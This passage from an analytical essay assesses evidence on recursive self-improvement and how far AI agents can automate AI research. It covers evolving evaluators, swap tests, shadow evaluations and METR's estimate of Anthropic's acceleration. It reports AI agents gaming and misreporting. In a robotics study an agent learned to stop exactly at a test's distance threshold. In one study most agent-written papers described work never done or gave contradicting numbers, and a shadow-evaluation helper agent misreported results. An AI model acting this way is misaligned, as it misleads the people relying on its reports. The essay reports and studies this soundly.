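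In an eight-day run, the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one.

The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, while the final version divides its effort among five strategies, ranging from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites. It also reads a summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full record, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and so allowed more attempts on the same budget. One accepted change, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores, never altered the agent's choice on the outside benchmarks. Another repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one case failed, so part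 of the rise in the grade may reflect better scoring rather than better research.

### Letting the evaluator change

A fixed test stops being useful when agents have nearly mastered it, and some work has no automatic test at all. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. (In biology, the Red Queen hypothesis holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.)

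The system divides its search into periods. During each period, one fixed evaluator, such as an AI code reviewer, grades every agent while the system develops rival evaluators. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it better reproduces known verdicts, such as whether people accepted or rejected a code change. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, since they are not comparable with the new ones.

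Iacob and colleagues compared this with a search whose evaluator never changed. In both searches, GPT-6 Astra rewrote a programming harness at high reasoning effort, then tried out the new versions on programming tasks at low effort. The table shows how many unseen tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark each harness solved at three levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Simple harness | Harness from the fixed-evaluator search | Harness from the evolving-evaluator search |
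|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

With the model at low reasoning effort, the new harness did almost as well as the simple one did at high effort. But when both ran at high effort, the new harness led by less than three points, so developers could have got most of the benefit by keeping the simple harness and letting the model reason for longer.

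The results are less convincing for work without an objective test. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers written by the best evolved agent and 21.8% of those by the agent from the search with a fixed evaluator. But no human reviewed the papers, and one of the four AI reviewers came from the same search as the best evolved agent. On olympiad proofs, the evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a human-designed system averaged 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues left out their own grader, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

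The Red Queen system also can't change the human verdicts and program tests that its evaluators have to reproduce. It can find a better evaluator of code, but people set the standard for good code in advance.

### What takes the place of human judgement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, argues that every self-improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can replace human judgement. In autoresearch, for example, the loss after five minutes of training replaces a researcher's opinion of whether a change is worth keeping. That works only if changes that improve a small model trained for five minutes also improve a large one trained for months.

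Chen and colleagues rank the signals by strength, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. They observe that systems with stronger signals show stronger self-improvement. Nearly all the systems in the survey improve against a fixed outside standard, which Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement. Open-ended self-improvement would also revise the standard. That would take more than a better verifier, because someone or something must first decide what is worth evaluating.

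*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes that verification, not capability, determines where self-improvement can work. This fits the evidence so far, but the paper's further claim that no loop creates capability is harder to accept. AlphaEvolve's multiplication method was not in Gemini's training text, and the evaluator could recognise it but not produce it. If combining abilities that Gemini already had doesn't count as creating something new, then most human discoveries don't count either.

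### Do the gains continue or level off?

A loop that works on a fixed task with a fixed model will eventually run out of improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes, but continued when improved agents made them. On DeepSWE, the search with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better agents, while the Red Queen system kept finding them. In both cases, letting the system change one more of its parts delayed the plateau. Neither run was long enough to show whether progress would plateau later.

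AIDE² may have come close to the limit of what rewriting the harness can achieve with the same small model and budget. It made five of its seven accepted changes in the first 47 steps. Srikanth and colleagues later started six more runs from the version at step 47. Their final grades averaged about 0.78, almost the same as the original run's.

The longest of these experiments is the clearest case of stagnation. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, had OpenAI models rewrite the software of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents made discoveries. When the robot couldn't see the condiments, they asked for a model that plans where to look, found a bug in it and wrote a search skill. Changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

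The task had about fifteen steps, and the robot had to get all of them right, so a better first step didn't help if a later one always failed. Most attempts failed early, so most of the evidence and nearly all the accepted changes concerned the first step, which was perception. The robot's vision software could find shelves but could not tell which one was on top. The agents kept adding geometric rules, until one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. In each of the last twenty rounds, the robot failed to find the top shelf in three of the four test scenes.

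Wang argues that improvements accumulate only if the evidence shows the real cause of a failure, the agent can change whatever needs changing, and the test can detect an improvement. Programming usually meets all three conditions, because a failed test points to code that the agent can edit and retest with little effort. With the robot, people had to repair the tests and other supporting software about twice for every change the system accepted. For example, one test counted the arm as having reached an object once it was within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

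Wang concludes that the agent was rarely what limited progress. Switching from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra partway through did not solve the task, but Astra ran at a lower reasoning effort, so this was not a fair comparison of the two models. The study was also a single experiment without a control group, so it can't show that every such robot would get stuck.

### A better product or a better improver?

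Good's argument requires machines that get better at improving machines. A better programming agent is not necessarily a better improver, meaning one that achieves larger gains from the same starting point with the same resources. The main AIDE² run could not show that the improver had improved, because the human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents rewrote themselves, and this search did better than one with a fixed improver. But the two searches soon had different agents to work on, and some agents may be easier to improve than others, so the result does not establish that the agents had become better improvers.

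*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, an October 2026 audit of published claims, describes two programs that both score zero. Any improver can add 10 points to the first and 80 to the second. If the old improver works on the first program and the new improver on the second, the new one looks eight times as good even though it is no better. An excellent new improver may also look weak because the program it works on is already close to its limit. A single run therefore can't show whether the improver got better, even if its gains speed up or level off.

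Nor does the number of accepted changes settle the matter. Suppose that all 99 proposals are useless and their scores differ only by chance. The second score has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of accepted changes is then

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, but only two in one repeat and four in the other. These counts would not be very surprising if none of the changes had helped. The results on the four outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence that the research agent improved.

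The audit covers 114 studies, of which 90 describe their system as recursive self-improvement. Only 20 of the 90 ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently. Twenty-six claim to have produced a better improver, and 23 of these report some related comparison, but only four gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget. An AI system did most of the initial classification, and a human check of a random sample suggests that it overrated how well studies had tested their final products. The figure of four is more reliable because an independent human coder classified the comparisons between improvers.

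### The test for true recursion

Those four studies ran an experiment called a swap test. Researchers make identical copies of a system, let the old improver work on some and the new improver on the others, and give both the same model, time and money. They then test the resulting systems on tasks that neither improver used. If the new improver's copies perform better across repeated runs, the improver itself has improved.

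Three of the four studies found that the later improver did better, and the fourth had mixed results. In the MetaRSI experiment, the original improver added 4.9 points to its copy and the updated one added 7.2. This is direct evidence of one recursive step, which AIDE² and the two Gödel machines have not provided.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar comparison, which they call an ignition test. They put the research agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent that had discovered it in charge of three more. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

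More runs would help, but it can take many. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference *d* between two averages takes about 16 × (*s*/*d*)² runs of each kind, where *s* is the typical variation between runs. If grades typically varied by 0.01 and the real difference were 0.005, researchers would need about 64 runs with each improver. Each run would take about four days at the pace of the main AIDE² run.

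To find out whether self-improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations, letting each new improver produce the next and comparing the two from the same starting point. The results would show whether each improver's advantage over its predecessor holds up or shrinks, which Good's argument doesn't settle.

The cost of producing each improver matters too. Pu and colleagues recommend equal budgets for the comparison and a separate account of the total cost. For example, an improver that cost $50,000 to develop and saved $2,000 on each later improvement would recover its cost only after 25 improvements, and a better one might have replaced it by then. The accounting would be hardest for a system that trains its own successors, because every generation in the comparison could require new training runs.

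## Can AI agents do the research that builds better AI?

AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and the agents that rewrite themselves all start work after people have chosen a goal and a way to score it. AI research includes a lot of work before that point and some after it, so an agent that is excellent at engineering could still waste months on a question that doesn't matter. Suppose a team wants models to stop forgetting old skills when they learn new ones. The team has to choose this question over others, form hypotheses about a remedy and design an experiment to test whether it works. The engineering comes next, when the team writes the code and keeps the training runs going. Finally, the team has to read the results and decide whether to continue, stop or start over.

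### Engineering tasks with a score

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview has a large lead over people on this task, but the size of the speed-up also depends on how much waste the starting code contains. AlphaEvolve had far less room for improvement in Google's own training code, where it saved 1%.

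Everyday engineering problems are less clearly defined than this test. On the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. These percentages are rough, because another Claude model judges which sessions succeed and the mix of tasks changes over time. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and finished two or three days' work in about two hours. This task was open-ended only in that nobody knew the cause of the crashes, since it was easy to tell when they had stopped.

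Agents also do well at training small models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a project by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline at training a model of GPT-2's size quickly. It also mentions OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. That would be a real step in building a commercial model. But OpenAI's 81-page system card, the document that describes the models' abilities and risks, does not mention Sol's contribution, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work it did.

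Newer models also help people more on such tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task.

### Agents that search for training methods

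Agents can also form the hypotheses if someone supplies the question and a way to score the results. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computation. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

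In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on several tests of the misbehaviour and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

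On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not see its results and revise it, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that people choose the tests, agents produce many candidate methods, and people then refine the best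 ones.

More surprisingly, human ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents were not especially inventive, since 98% of their methods against sycophancy used the same basic approach. The starting point may matter little on problems like these, because an agent can try something else half an hour later.

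Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten problems Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the model behaved almost as well in general.

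### Designing experiments and reading the results

Researchers often use the word "taste" for the judgement that goes into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the last two of these separately from programming skill. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent carries it out, and the model reads the report and designs the next one. Human experts attempted the same eight tasks with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one GPU. The main result is a ratio:

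compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computation as the best expert on each task, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

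The quality of the final results, measured against the experts' final scores, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without the same acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the agents' solutions with the literature, and it found none with a component that nobody had published before. It found none among the experts' solutions either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

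The models had some weaknesses in interpreting their results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Models also did worse when they had to work out what counted as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The lower figure overstates its disadvantage, because the experts it was compared with had seen the scores, but the test is still relevant because real research seldom comes with a scoring program.

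### The shadow evaluation

No program can grade an open-ended research paper, and peer review at AI conferences is unreliable. Experiments at NeurIPS, a leading one, suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first one accepts. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues therefore used graders who already knew the question well. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing it, and the paper's authors grade the result.

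The research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The personas paper studied how the personalities that language models adopt are structured and how developers can control them. The TabPFN paper studied a type of neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ too much from what the network has seen. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPU time and full web access. People fixed a bug in the harness, granted the last of the six days as an extension and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice on the research.

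| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing GPU machines by themselves, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their literature reviews impressed the graders, and their opening hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the final papers misrepresented results.

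The agents failed in what they did after their early ideas ran into trouble. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring problems:

- **Poor judgement of what good research requires.** The agents relied on small or hand-picked datasets. After a few methods of detecting changed data had failed, the TabPFN agent argued that no method of that kind could work, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".
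- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment.
- **Failure to start over.** The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but never changed direction again.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
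- **Drifting from instructions.** Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, though the agents had been told about it at the start.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial changes to data. It spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Nearly all the other problems recurred.

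Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Both graders were co-authors of the evaluation and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the evaluation's organisers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. They released the reviews and most of the material so that others could check their reading of it. The scores were low enough that mild bias is unlikely to explain them, but the harness may have made some difference. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, mentions an expert who thought a stricter harness would solve some of the problems.

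The age of the models is a bigger reason for caution, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released much stronger ones. A trial without reasoning had produced even worse papers, so the agents' performance depended on how well they could reason.

### Newer models on open-ended work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test from October that asks agents to discover a new training technique. Their results were compared with a method from a recent paper that the models had not seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's gains, though they used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This result concerns a single method, but it helps explain the shadow evaluation. The agents in this test could measure their progress and still fell far short, so the lack of a score can't be the only thing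 holding agents back.

The results were even worse in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), which covers mostly natural science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for continuing their own work, along with conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

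In the shadow evaluation, the lead agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five misreported results before they reached the final draft. Such checks may prevent some false claims, though they did not make the research good.

### Can models recognise a good research idea?

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested more directly how models choose research questions. It gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments and ranked them by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate agent then attempted all five.

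Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. A model's top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. If the AI auditors judged correctly, the models can produce worthwhile ideas but aren't much good at telling which of them to run.

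*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models with humans at judging research proposals. AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick it 77% of the time.

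With 92 pairs, random guessing has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so even a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models of the time on general tests of agents. Progress in other abilities therefore does not seem to have improved this kind of judgement much.

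The test measures agreement with experts, though, and experts can be wrong about which proposals would work. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. But results from political science are consistent with the low scores. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

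### Is judgement a lasting bottleneck or the next ability to arrive?

Anthropic considers it possible that research taste is an ability like any other, which models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Its evidence comes from 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next. Given only the work up to that point, Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude model that could see how the session ended. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, the figures show improvement between models but not that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

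TasteVal gives this view more support. Hiding the score roughly halved the multipliers of both models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested. But Opus 5.0's multiplier was still about nine times that of the older Opus 4.5, compared with about eight times when the score was visible. Models thus seem to be improving at messy tasks about as fast as at tidy ones, although four tasks are too few to be sure.

Those who expect a lasting bottleneck can reply that it is hard to train a model to choose research questions, because the feedback may take years to arrive. Models are also improving slowly at predicting results, a skill that would help them choose experiments. If the trend that Jaffe and Sherburn measured continues, models will not close 90% of the gap between a crude guess and the best possible prediction until about October 2030.

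I think both views are right about different abilities.

 

AI agents are quickly getting better at choosing the next experiment, where results come back within hours, and may already do this as well as experts on some tasks. There is little sign yet that they can judge which research programme to pursue or when to abandon one.

### Can trial and error replace judgement?

An agent with poor judgement can make up for it by trying more ideas, if each trial is cheap. In the experiments on misbehaviour, each problem took about 150 half-hour runs, or 75 GPU hours. That costs less than $200 at $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn assume for a similar GPU. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each added at most $960. Together, the GPU time and the agents cost about as much as one working day of an experienced researcher at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

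The cost changes completely when an idea needs a large test. Suppose that one idea in 100 works, so that finding a good one takes 100 trials on average. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in 20, it takes only 20 trials:

| Cost of one trial | 100 trials | 20 trials | Saved by better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on one GPU: $1.25 | $125 | $25 | $100 |
| A week on 10,000 GPUs: $4.2 million | $420 million | $84 million | $336 million |

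Developers avoid most of this expense by testing ideas on small models first, but the results don't always hold for large ones, so someone still has to judge which results to trust. The methods against misbehaviour carried over to somewhat larger models, but the method for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to commercial ones.

Agents can also use computation to think instead of to run trials. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, and it began to predict results and set conditions for abandoning a run. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its costs by 53%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero.

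More computation doesn't help an agent that uses it poorly. Older models in TasteVal often spent their remaining hours adjusting the settings of their first solution, and both of the main agents in the shadow evaluation stopped with most of their credits unspent. Trial and error also needs a measure of success. It can find the best remedy for forgetting once someone has decided forgetting is the problem and built a test for it, but it can't show whether the GPUs should have been used on a different problem.

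## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research may mean that a company produces more code, that its staff feel faster, that particular tasks take less time, or that its models are improving more quickly. Agents that run experiments needing little compute overnight, for example, save researchers time, but the next model doesn't necessarily arrive any sooner. Only the rate at which models improve bears directly on Good's argument, and an increase in that rate is the hardest of these changes to attribute to AI.

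Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and an agent makes that part four times as fast. The same work now takes 28 hours, so the researcher is about 1.4 times as fast overall. If the researcher spends the 12 free hours on more code, code output quadruples while everything else stays the same. And if experiments are all queued for the same chips, the company's models may improve no faster than before.

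### Timed trials and self-reports

In the first half of 2025, METR timed 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

AI tools were much weaker then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about the present. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but reported in February that the results were unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, which would make AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part. It also could not time tasks reliably when developers ran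 several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than in 2025, but could no longer use the trial to measure by how much.

Companies can still estimate the speedup by asking their staff. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic valued its AI no more and no less than having technical employees who worked without AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

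By October, the reported gain had tripled. Employees who answered informal Slack polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated this as very loose evidence. Correcting for an error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would still leave them eight times as fast, but nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff misjudge their speed to the same degree. Even an accurate estimate would not measure how much faster the company's models are improving. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers may need to be about ten times as fast to double the rate of improvement.

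Anthropic's February risk report used a more formal survey to argue that there was very little risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

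### Eight times as much code

Anthropic credited Claude with more than 80% of its new code in May 2026 and reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2021–2024. But in its August risk report, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

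Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, thinks the eightfold increase implies more than that. Suppose coding used to take half a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that researchers can partly substitute code for other work, for example by running five quick experiments instead of working out which one to run. In a standard economic model that allows this, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times as much code would then raise output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. In every model Kwa considers, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output.

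The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. This is doubtful because code becomes less valuable when it takes almost no effort to write. One reader replied to Kwa that a team may now test many more product ideas in code and still find good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with the modelling. Code counts therefore can't show whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two, and measuring the models directly is the better approach.

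### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

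The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees could first use them. These dates matter because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd notes that it seems to include more coding and agent tasks than the original. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025, and got different results depending on how it did the analysis:

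| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times |

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

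METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean the main analysis overstates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the analysis that includes them. Most of the team settled on about two for "well-specified tasks", though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

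The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. That explanation no longer works once the newer internal models are included. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

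A jump could still account for part of the increase. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fit the data quite well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. The evidence is good for some acceleration but weaker for a doubling.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

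A company can speed up by buying more chips, hiring more people or adopting a better method from a competitor. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not hiring or competitors' methods. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

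Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher said that before AI, some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of programming, and that people now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. They mostly described AI helping people, although some saw early signs of AI working more autonomously in parts of model training.

nostalgebraist, who noted that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, suggests that both did so by scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because they were not yet good enough. If the same method explains Anthropic's in late 2025, AI's contribution could be much smaller than 80%.

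METR's distinction between 2025 and 2026 is a partial reply, since a new training method might have started the acceleration and AI assistance might now be sustaining it. But OpenAI also kept up its faster pace after 2024, so Anthropic's sustained pace is not by itself evidence of help from AI. A second acceleration at Anthropic that no new training method explained would be much better evidence. METR may already have better evidence, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

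### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR kept control of its own methods and conclusions. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

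The commercial reason for the redactions is believable. If METR learned that a training technique had made AI assistance much more effective, publishing it would help Anthropic's competitors. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Outsiders can criticise the calculation of 1.9, but most of the evidence behind the 80% is hidden. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

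The redactions also affect METR's most important claim about the near future, that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks, so readers can't check whether METR looked closely at the most likely ones, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a doubling without such a shortage refutes the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks, but that these bottlenecks could still appear later.

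### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangers from its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI doing AI research rather than to growth in computation or other inputs.

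The risk report that Anthropic published in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, but Brinsa describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

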